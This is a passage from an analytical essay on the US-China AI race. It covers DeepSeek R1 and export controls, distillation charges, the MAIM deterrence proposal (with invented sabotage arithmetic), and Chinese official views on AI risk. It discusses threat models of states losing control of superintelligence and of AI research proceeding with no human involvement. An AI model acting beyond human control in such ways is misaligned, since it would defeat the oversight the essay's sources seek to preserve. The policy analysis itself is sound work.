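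A lead would also change how sure each side needed to be of the other before agreeing to pause. In the middle row of the example, if the United States had an 80% chance of winning a safe race, and its lead gave it time for precautions that cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20%, racing together would be worth 0.67 to the United States and 0.29 to China. China would then need to be only 73% sure of American restraint before it paused, down from 84%, which supports the hawks' claim that a lead would make Beijing more willing to negotiate. But the United States would need to be 91% sure of Chinese restraint.

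## The DeepSeek R1 release as a test of both sides' predictions

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and that anyone could download and run. The release gave people reason to doubt that America's lead in AI would last, and a lead provides time or bargaining power only if it lasts. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest for American high-school students, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 79.2%. R1 did a little worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions and much worse on simple questions of fact.

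### How DeepSeek trained R1, and for how much

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers started with V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek had released a month earlier, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for a right answer in the right format. The training algorithm then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. With this training alone, and without being shown how to reason, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the mathematics contest and began writing longer answers in which it checked its own work. Those answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added worked examples and further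 rounds of training to produce R1.

DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, the slowed-down chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's published costs assume that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
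| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The V3 cost figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the cost claim "misleading" for that reason. Press reports said DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion, but it trained V3 on only 2,048. Still, the figure looks accurate for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that V3 needed 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

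DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, NBC DFW reported, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 came out. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said the model proved Trump right and that the order "hamstrung American AI companies", according to Transformer. A close race is a reason to weigh the burden of regulation, but R1 was not evidence that this order had slowed anyone down.

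### Who had predicted what

Hawks expected chip controls to keep China well behind. A few weeks before R1's release, Dario Amodei argued for stronger controls in an article with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They wrote that Huawei's best chips were much less capable than Nvidia's and that China might not be able to make enough of them.

Some opponents of racing also thought China was too far behind to matter. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on LessWrong, collects examples. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against building superintelligence, had said on a podcast two years earlier that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". A forum user had written that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with the United States to develop AGI. According to the post, the community was confidently wrong in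 one direction and had not admitted it. Leahy replied that only American companies were stoking a race when he spoke, and that the world had since become worse.

Others made better predictions. Aschenbrenner had expected China to stay in the race. Gwern, relaying Steve Hsu's impressions, had said China would follow a few years behind. (A commenter on *Gwern on creating your own AI race* thought Gwern had blurred Hsu's point, which was that people in China were quietly confident they could get their AI training done despite the chip war.) Werner and the chip sellers had warned that controls would spur China to do more for itself.

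Hardly anyone seems to have foreseen that China's best models would be free to download. One reader of *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* recalled that people were surprised because they had imagined something more like a secret Manhattan Project.

### Amodei's defence of the controls

Critics of the export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Nine days after the release, Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls more important.

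Amodei first disputed that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered the better model, 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". The cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold each year, and he judged V3 to be behind by about a factor of two on the cost curve, so a model about eight times cheaper than the American ones was a normal result. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute fit this well, at 27 trillion trillion operations for Sonnet (a speculative figure) and 3.4 trillion trillion for V3. Amodei thought the only novelty was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve the expected cost reduction. He considered R1 less of an achievement than V3 because it essentially replicated o1. A reader of the essay's LessWrong copy, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export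 Controls*, wondered whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero.

Amodei argued that efficiency gains do not make chips less valuable. A company that gets more from each chip trains a better model on the same budget, and a rival with more chips can use the same method to train an even better one. This is persuasive, but it implies only that controls can preserve a gap between the best models. A follower can still reach any fixed level of capability, including a dangerous one.

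His claim that the controls were working is weaker. DeepSeek reportedly had a mix of H800s, H20s and smuggled H100s, and he reasoned that without controls it would have had only H100s. But he also wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more short of resources than American companies. If so, R1 is little evidence of what happens when controls cause a serious shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, however, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. Hawks can cite this as evidence that the controls hurt, though it could also help their critics explain why DeepSeek worked so hard on efficiency.

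Amodei also forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. If China could not get that many, he expected that only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. ChinaTalk estimates that China now has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, though many companies share them. About two-thirds of that comes from Chinese-made chips, which Amodei had said would not compete any time soon, and from chips rented abroad, which he did not mention.

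He was also too optimistic about smuggling. He wrote that traders could hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion. His figures for DeepSeek imply a price of $20,000 per chip, which would make the smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's middle estimate worth about $9 billion.

### How far behind China has been

Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged by 4 to 14 months. The table compares some Chinese models from 2025 with strong American ones released shortly before them.

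| Chinese model | Score | American model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (May) | 141.8 | o3 (April) | 146.8 | 5.0 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 (July) | 145.3 | Grok 4 (July) | 147.4 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November) | 145.1 | GPT-5 Pro (October) | 150.3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December) | 144.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November) | 154.0 | 9.4 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the gap in July may not have been real. But in the second half of the year, the American models in the table improved while the Chinese ones barely did. This is what one would expect if Amodei was right to predict in January that the gap in computing power would grow greatly with the next generation of clusters.

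The gap then narrowed again. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A Mozilla report found the same four-month gap for Chinese open-weight models and found that they were far cheaper to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Stanford University's annual AI Index went further in April 2026 and reported that the gap "has effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025 and that the leading American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. China did this with far less private investment in AI, which The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts at $12.4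 billion, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States.

However, a small percentage difference in scores can still reflect a real lag. On Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap of early 2026 was 8 points, which was only about 5% of GPT-5's score but as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, then by far the largest open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted the results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, and K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. A week later British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which included a test of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3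 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported an overall score of 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The American lead was large in hacking, which matters more to anyone worried about catastrophe than most of what benchmarks measure.

China has followed faster than Gwern described, in months where he had written of years. The people who thought it too far behind to matter were wrong. Hawks can say that the American lead has survived every Chinese release so far. But it has mostly stayed well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, and by early 2026 it was shorter than Aschenbrenner's six-month pause. (These comparisons cover released models. The labs' best internal systems could be closer together or further apart.)

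Some cooperation advocates conclude that there is little point in racing for a lead because no lead can be held. A LessWrong commenter argued that R1 should make companies slow down, because a fast follower reduces the profits of whoever goes first. The post's author asked for evidence that companies were slowing down. American companies have since invested heavily in AI, which suggests they were not.

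### The dispute over distillation

Some of China's progress may have come from copying. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. The agencies said that the companies sent millions of requests, often through resellers known as "transfer stations" that helped them get around regional blocks, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the value of the copied data.

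The advisory's evidence about the original R1 is weak. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them came out after R1, so DeepSeek could not have used them to train the version that shook the markets. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek may have used the eight for later versions, such as the updated R1 of May 2025 or V3.2 that December.

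DeepSeek's account is only partly reassuring. Guo and colleagues write that V3's initial training data came from web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, which they say was unintentional. Amodei took no position on the matter in his essay and accepted DeepSeek's description of its training.

The dates are less of a problem for the charge against Moonshot. The agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Fable 5 was available by June 2026, the month before K3 came out.

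China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That is true, and the agencies also call it legitimate and useful. DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into smaller models, two of them based on Meta's Llama. The ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address the actual disagreement, which is over whether a company may distil a competitor's model when the terms of use forbid it.

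If the agencies are right about how much Chinese companies depend on distillation, both sides gain an argument. Hawks can say that companies that rely on copying stronger models will struggle to take the lead, and that blocking access would slow China down. Cooperation advocates can say that American companies give away part of their lead whenever they sell access to their best models. Keeping a model private would protect that lead, but the company would lose revenue it needs to build the next one.

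### DeepSeek's safety record

Hawks also predicted that Chinese developers would take less care, and some evidence from DeepSeek supports this, including its poor result in a US government test of how it responded to malicious requests. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei discussed DeepSeek producing information about biological weapons.

Guo and colleagues rate R1's inherent safety as "moderate", about the same as that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. They rate it much higher when a separate risk control system screens its inputs and outputs. But people who download R1 can run it without that system, and the researchers acknowledge that further training could remove the model's built-in protections. Open weights carry these risks whichever country they come from. Open release also weakens the argument that a lead provides a safety buffer, since capabilities that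 American companies guard carefully may be available to anybody a few months later.

### What the evidence cannot settle

Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without export controls. A lag of four to seven months could mean that the controls had little effect, or that they kept China from catching up.

It is equally hard to say whether a scarcity of chips made DeepSeek efficient. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored almost the same as the original R1 on Epoch AI's index and took slightly more computing power to train. An American company with plenty of chips could therefore be about as efficient as DeepSeek, though OpenAI released its model seven months later and could learn from DeepSeek's published methods.

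R1 also left open whether China is racing to AGI. The LessWrong post listed Garrison Lovely among those who had been wrong, because of his article on the commission's report. He replied that he had never said China wasn't racing, only that the commission had no evidence that it was, though at the time he had also called the lack of evidence fairly convincing. He accepted that DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI, but argued that a successful company is a long way from a national project. The post's author answered that China had caught up, whether or not it was called a race. But catching up shows what Chinese companies can do, and a government that simply wanted useful AI would also welcome R1.

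Pressed for a test, Lovely said he would look for something dramatic, such as a government concentrating large amounts of computing power in projects it owned or had contracted. Transformer found no concerted move of that kind by Beijing in 2026.

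## Deterrence by threat of sabotage as a middle position

Katzke and Futerman argued that the danger of a Chinese attack was a reason for the United States not to race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a policy of deterrence based on the same danger. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 warning about extinction from AI. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The paper came out in March 2025, six weeks after DeepSeek released R1.

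The strategy has three parts. Deterrence means that states threaten to sabotage any project that could let one of them dominate the rest. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous know-how away from terrorists, partly by tracking chips and enforcing export controls. Competitiveness means that states may still strengthen themselves, for example by using AI in their armed forces and making AI chips at home in case they lose access to Taiwan's. Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer this strategy to a voluntary pause, which they don't think would hold, and to an American monopoly on superintelligence, which they expect rivals to resist.

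### How the threat would work

The case for deterrence starts from the dangers that Katzke and Futerman described, that whoever builds superintelligence may use it to dominate rivals or may lose control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the plan, that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peace would not reassure Russia. A loss of control would endanger even America's allies. Other countries therefore have a reason to stop a superintelligence project before it succeeds.

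Rival states also have the means to sabotage each other's AI projects. Frontier models need data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A government that understands this should expect its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and so should not make one. This standoff is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

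An attacker would escalate in steps, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that escalating slowly gives the other side several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure was enough. To keep the conflict from getting out of control, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss the escalation steps in advance, build large data centres away from cities and accept inspections.

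The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch its missiles because the other could still retaliate. The resemblance is loose, because a state using MAIM acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and think critics are wrong to hold it to the standards of MAD. For instance, Wildeford and Delaney had objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it might be unclear who was behind an AI attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it couldn't identify the saboteur.

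That is a fair answer, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Mazarr's more basic objection, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace held because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM requires that both sides always be able to strike first successfully. Hendrycks and Khoja ask less of MAIM than of MAD, since they want it to last some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

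### When an attack would pay

Suppose China is deciding whether to disable an American project. Let p be the probability that the project, if nobody interferes, ends in American dominance or in an AI that nobody controls, and let L be China's loss in that case. Sabotage costs C in money, exposed spies and diplomatic damage. It leads to war with probability e, and a war costs W. If the sabotage is sure to work, China gains by attacking when

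p × L > C + e × W

In this example, L is 100 and W is 200, on the assumption that China's leaders would find a nuclear war even worse than American dominance. If p is 30%, the left side is 30. For an open cyberattack with C = 2 and e = 6%, the right side is 14, so China attacks.

But if sabotage stops the project only with probability s, the left side becomes s × p × L. A cyberattack with a 40% chance of success has an expected benefit of only 12, so China holds back. The table shows how sure China would have to be of the danger for each kind of attack to be better than doing nothing.

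| Attack | Chance of success (s) | Cost (C) | Chance of war (e) | C + e × W | Worthwhile if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 1 | 1% | 3 | 15% |
| Open cyberattack | 40% | 2 | 6% | 14 | 35% |
| Missile strike | 80% | 5 | 25% | 55 | 69% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real dilemma. China can justify mild sabotage early on, but it probably won't work. It can justify a serious attack only when it is fairly sure of the danger, and by then it may be too late. The numbers also show why China would move up the ladder in steps. Even if China were certain of the danger, the cyberattack would be a slightly better choice than the missiles (a net gain of 26 against 25), so it would use missiles only after the cyberattack had failed.

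The United States can change this calculation by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If that threat doubled the chance of war after an open cyberattack from 6% to 12%, China would need to estimate p at above 65% before acting.

Since p is China's estimate, beliefs about AI could start a war even if they were wrong. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that would push a state towards a preventive attack. The newsletter Import AI summarises their answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". According to the newsletter, this creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how much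 AI could change the world may make them more willing to attack, while keeping quiet leaves them ignorant of an enormous development.

MAIM has this problem because its threats are credible only if leaders believe that a rival's superintelligence would ruin them, and a leader who believes that is also more likely to strike by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the argument can be kept quiet anyway. They say that many American national security analysts already know it, and that people should assume Chinese analysts do too.

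Deterrence therefore requires that China be able to see how the American project is progressing, since otherwise it cannot estimate p. Washington must know what would provoke an attack. China must have enough time to act between that provocation and the project's completion, and it must have an attack that is likely to work and that it would be willing to carry out. For deterrence to be mutual, the same conditions must hold with the roles reversed.

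### Seeing the danger in time

Satellites can count missile silos but show little about the models inside a data centre. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might spread their work over many sites or hide it underground. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, makes the difficulty of observing AI progress its main objection. A foreign spy would have to judge a model's capabilities from a distance. According to MIRI, even the developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can improve a model considerably after its initial training.

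Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state could get better information about its rival by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack when its rival crosses a line if it needs the inspections to know whether the line has been crossed. The state could threaten to attack something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, but that looks like blackmail and would be much more dangerous.

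The reasoning is not entirely circular, since the labs' poor security already makes some spying possible. But the strategy then depends on poor security that its own nonproliferation measures would fix. Labs would need security strong enough to keep their model weights from criminals and terrorists, as nonproliferation requires, while staying transparent and vulnerable to a rival government, as deterrence requires.

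Hendrycks proposes a threshold he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. This is much clearer than "AGI", which he and Khoja dismiss as a vacuous trigger. MIRI still expects "salami slicing", in which a developer automates a little more research each month and never takes a step large enough to justify an attack. That worry is more pressing if, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, coding agents already amount to the early stages of such a recursion, because nobody could name the day it started.

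Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how bad, and no rival has tried to find out. Lawyers also manage with inexact words such as "reasonable". But the cyberattack example is of limited help, because everybody would know if the American power grid went down, and the only doubt would be how Washington would respond. With automated research, the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened.

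The faster the recursion, the less time a government would have to act after the line was crossed. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that the recursion might take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. They would also accept earlier lines once states had better ways to check on each other.

MIRI wants to start with the earlier lines, and would restrict the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Foreigners can observe both far more easily than they can observe a research project. But enforcing limits this early would prevent advanced AI altogether, and MIRI accepts that this would delay some of its benefits for everyone. These early lines are also the hardest to defend with force, because p in the inequality is still low when a country is only building a chip factory,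 so its rival has less reason to carry out the threat.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Critics doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. RAND's first response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), came within days and questioned the threat's credibility. Mazarr has since restated their reason, which is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI points to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Though famous as a success, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage corrupts an AI training run, the developer can go back to an earlier saved copy. MIRI's essay also describes two tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which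 slowed both projects without stopping either. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

One reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the threat by arguing that the gap between a state's AI and its rival's is what endangers it, so stealing the leader's model would also count as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Delaney works, agrees that the gap matters more than any fixed level of AI. Theft is probably the most practical form of MAIM, because a thief doesn't have to destroy anything or reveal himself. It would also leave two countries with superintelligence instead of none, which helps with the fear of domination but does nothing about loss of control.

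Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state even if sabotage usually worked, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is destroyed. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the winner and the chance of being stopped is 80%. Racing then offers a 20% chance of gaining 100 and otherwise leaves the racer where it would have been anyway, apart from the money spent. Racing becomes a bad bet only if a racer that is stopped loses more than 25 beyond the loss of the project. If sabotage worked 99% of the time, an extra loss of just over 1 would be enough.

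This arithmetic leads to MIRI's distinction between denial, which means making sure the project fails, and punishment, which means making its builder suffer even if it succeeds. MIRI thinks sabotage is too unreliable to ensure that a superintelligence project fails, and that governments would therefore have to threaten broader punishment. That could mean attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would increase the risk of war.

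Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats could be useful even against a determined racer. If other states reserve their harshest threats for automated AI research, the racer has a reason to choose safer methods. It would also have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and refusing all talks while doing so would reveal its intentions to everyone else. They don't believe that a state expecting such a response would race regardless of the consequences. The reply shows that MAIM could slow a race and change its direction, which is a more modest claim than that it would deter every power from starting one.

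The critics' most serious objection is that the threats would themselves make war more likely. The RAND commentators predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger. They argue that, with or without MAIM, a country that cannot see what its rival is doing will be tempted to attack early, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war. They think agreed escalation ladders and inspections make the existing danger more manageable.

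They are right that MAIM did not create the incentive to attack. But they also want governments to treat a bid for superintelligence as close to an act of war and to accept sabotage more readily. Wildeford and Delaney noted that governments regard AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. The taboo against such attacks is useful, and MAIM would weaken it before the inspections that are supposed to replace it exist. It may be weakening anyway, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though as part of a wider conflict with the United States and not to stop anyone's AI development.

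### What each camp would gain and give up

Cooperation advocates would get a rule, absent from every hawkish plan, that forbids the United States as well as China from bidding for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja also present deterrence as a way to reach verified agreements, because wary governments will not accept limits that nobody can enforce. Hawks would get chip controls, military competition and a threat of force against Chinese projects.

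Supporters of the plan stressed different parts of it to different audiences. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed introducing the idea to the public, described MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage". The CAIS Action Fund, a sister organisation of Hendrycks's centre, urged policymakers to adopt the strategy, citing American leadership as one reason. When Hendrycks presented the paper to the safety community on LessWrong, in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, he put deterrence in the title and warned in the summary that voluntary pauses would not end the contest between governments.

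The strategy's two halves are hard to reconcile. Mazarr takes competitiveness to mean making sure that others don't reach superintelligence first. On that reading, one part of the strategy calls for the race that another part forbids. A narrower reading, in which states compete in everything short of superintelligence, avoids the contradiction. Chip controls create a similar tension. Keeping chips from terrorists doesn't threaten Beijing, but keeping them from China widens the gap between China and the United States, which raises p and gives China more reason to attack.

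To accept MAIM, hawks would have to give up the lead they most want. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hope to bargain after democracies have pulled ahead, but under MAIM China would sabotage their AI projects before they got there. Wildeford and Delaney describe how Washington could refuse MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this risky, but say it keeps a decisive American victory possible and isn't obviously more dangerous than MAIM without clear red lines. They also favour much of the rest of the strategy that includes MAIM, such as nonproliferation and competitiveness.

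RAND's analysts have moved towards a position outside both camps. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, much earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would justify a war. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps investing, watches China closely and protects its own infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. Under these plans, the United States would disperse, conceal and harden its data centres, but Hendrycks and Khoja regard some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation. If Mazarr is wrong and progress comes in a sudden leap, China would be unable to monitor or stop its rival.

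Cooperation advocates disagree more about when to act than about whether to use force. In 2023, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI objects that MAIM would let states come too close to superintelligence before anybody acted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more receptive to deterrence, and list "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" after international cooperation among the alternatives to racing. Rendall and colleagues give a reason for caution that applies directly to covert sabotage. A state that doesn't know a rival has already compromised its systems may enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided.

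Neither government appears to have adopted this way of thinking. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that Chinese experts see no moment of decisive disadvantage approaching. Yet the idea of attacking data centres has reached mainstream defence policy in Washington. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published a report by Jacob Stokes on how AGI could shift power between the two countries (CNAS, 2026). Stokes is sceptical of the more fantastical claims and stresses that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military strength. But he writes that in an extreme case Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI system, including before China had finished building it, and that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

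The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the recommendation as widely criticised and reckless. The recommendation covers only half of MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also asked the United States to accept that China could do the same to American data centres, which an American government would find harder to defend to its voters.

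## What China's leaders believe about catastrophic AI risk

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people in AI argue that America must slow down but can't, because China won't. He says many of them first admit that they are not China experts. Plans for pauses and deterrence also rest on guesses about China. A joint pause depends on China's government rating the risk of catastrophe highly, and deterrence on its fearing an American superintelligence enough to attack it. China's leaders have explained little of their thinking in public, so outsiders infer it from speeches, rules, budgets and the experts the leaders promote.

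### Speeches and party documents

Official warnings have moved up the hierarchy since 2021.

| Date | Who | Wording | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Science ministry | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Ethical norms |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum | "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" | Party goal |
| April 2025 | Politburo | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | Summary of a study session |
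| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Speech |

The Communist Party's leaders use the Third Plenum to set out their economic and social plans for the next five years. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that the party listed its AI goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests it had serious dangers in mind. But the official explanation of the goal mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations".

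Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, was more confident. In *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024), he wrote that Xi had put AI risk "front and centre" at the meeting and that cautious voices seemed to be winning in Beijing. He also cited a letter from Xi to Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who warns that AI could wipe out humanity. The letter praised Yao's scientific work, so it is poor evidence that Xi shares his fears.

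In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top two dozen officials, held only its second study session on AI and called for systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". That is more specific than the plenum's goal, but it could apply to a wave of AI-assisted fraud as well as to a rogue superintelligence.

In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) reports that he devoted one of the four parts of his speech to safety. His line about human control matches, at least in English, one in the science ministry's norms from five years earlier, so he was endorsing an existing principle at the highest level. He did not say what he thought might threaten that control.

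### Rules and safety frameworks

China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, according to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) describes a system in which developers must register and test their models. But the Communist Party wrote its binding rules mainly to control information. The tests required by the 2023 rules on generative AI check mostly for politically sensitive content.

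Some non-binding Chinese guidance mentions the risk of humans losing control of AI. The most important example is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a standards body under China's internet regulator. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the 2024 version mentioned AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control as an extreme scenario. The article likens that version to a declaration.

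Version 2.0, of September 2025, is more detailed. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it calls for humans to keep the final say at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It also calls for developers to leave sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. It is vaguer about open-weight models, warning that criminals could turn them into malicious models but proposing only a more careful assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next.

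Sheehan and Singer think the framework is meant mainly for Chinese officials and companies. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, though waiting a few days for the UN General Assembly would have given it a better audience for impressing foreigners. Ten days later, the standards body asked for help drafting a formal standard for grading AI risks. This is some of the best evidence that the concern is more than diplomacy.

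However, the framework covers nearly 30 risks, and Sheehan and Singer expect content control to remain the top priority. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, describes a ranking published by a major state-affiliated think tank in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank accepted that people could lose control of AGI but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. That may be close to the official view, and it differs from American safety researchers' view mostly on timing.

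More recent work on AI agents shows a similar balance. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight new standards. The report is mostly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy. In September 2026 the standards body issued a third version of its framework.

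### The scientists and their institute

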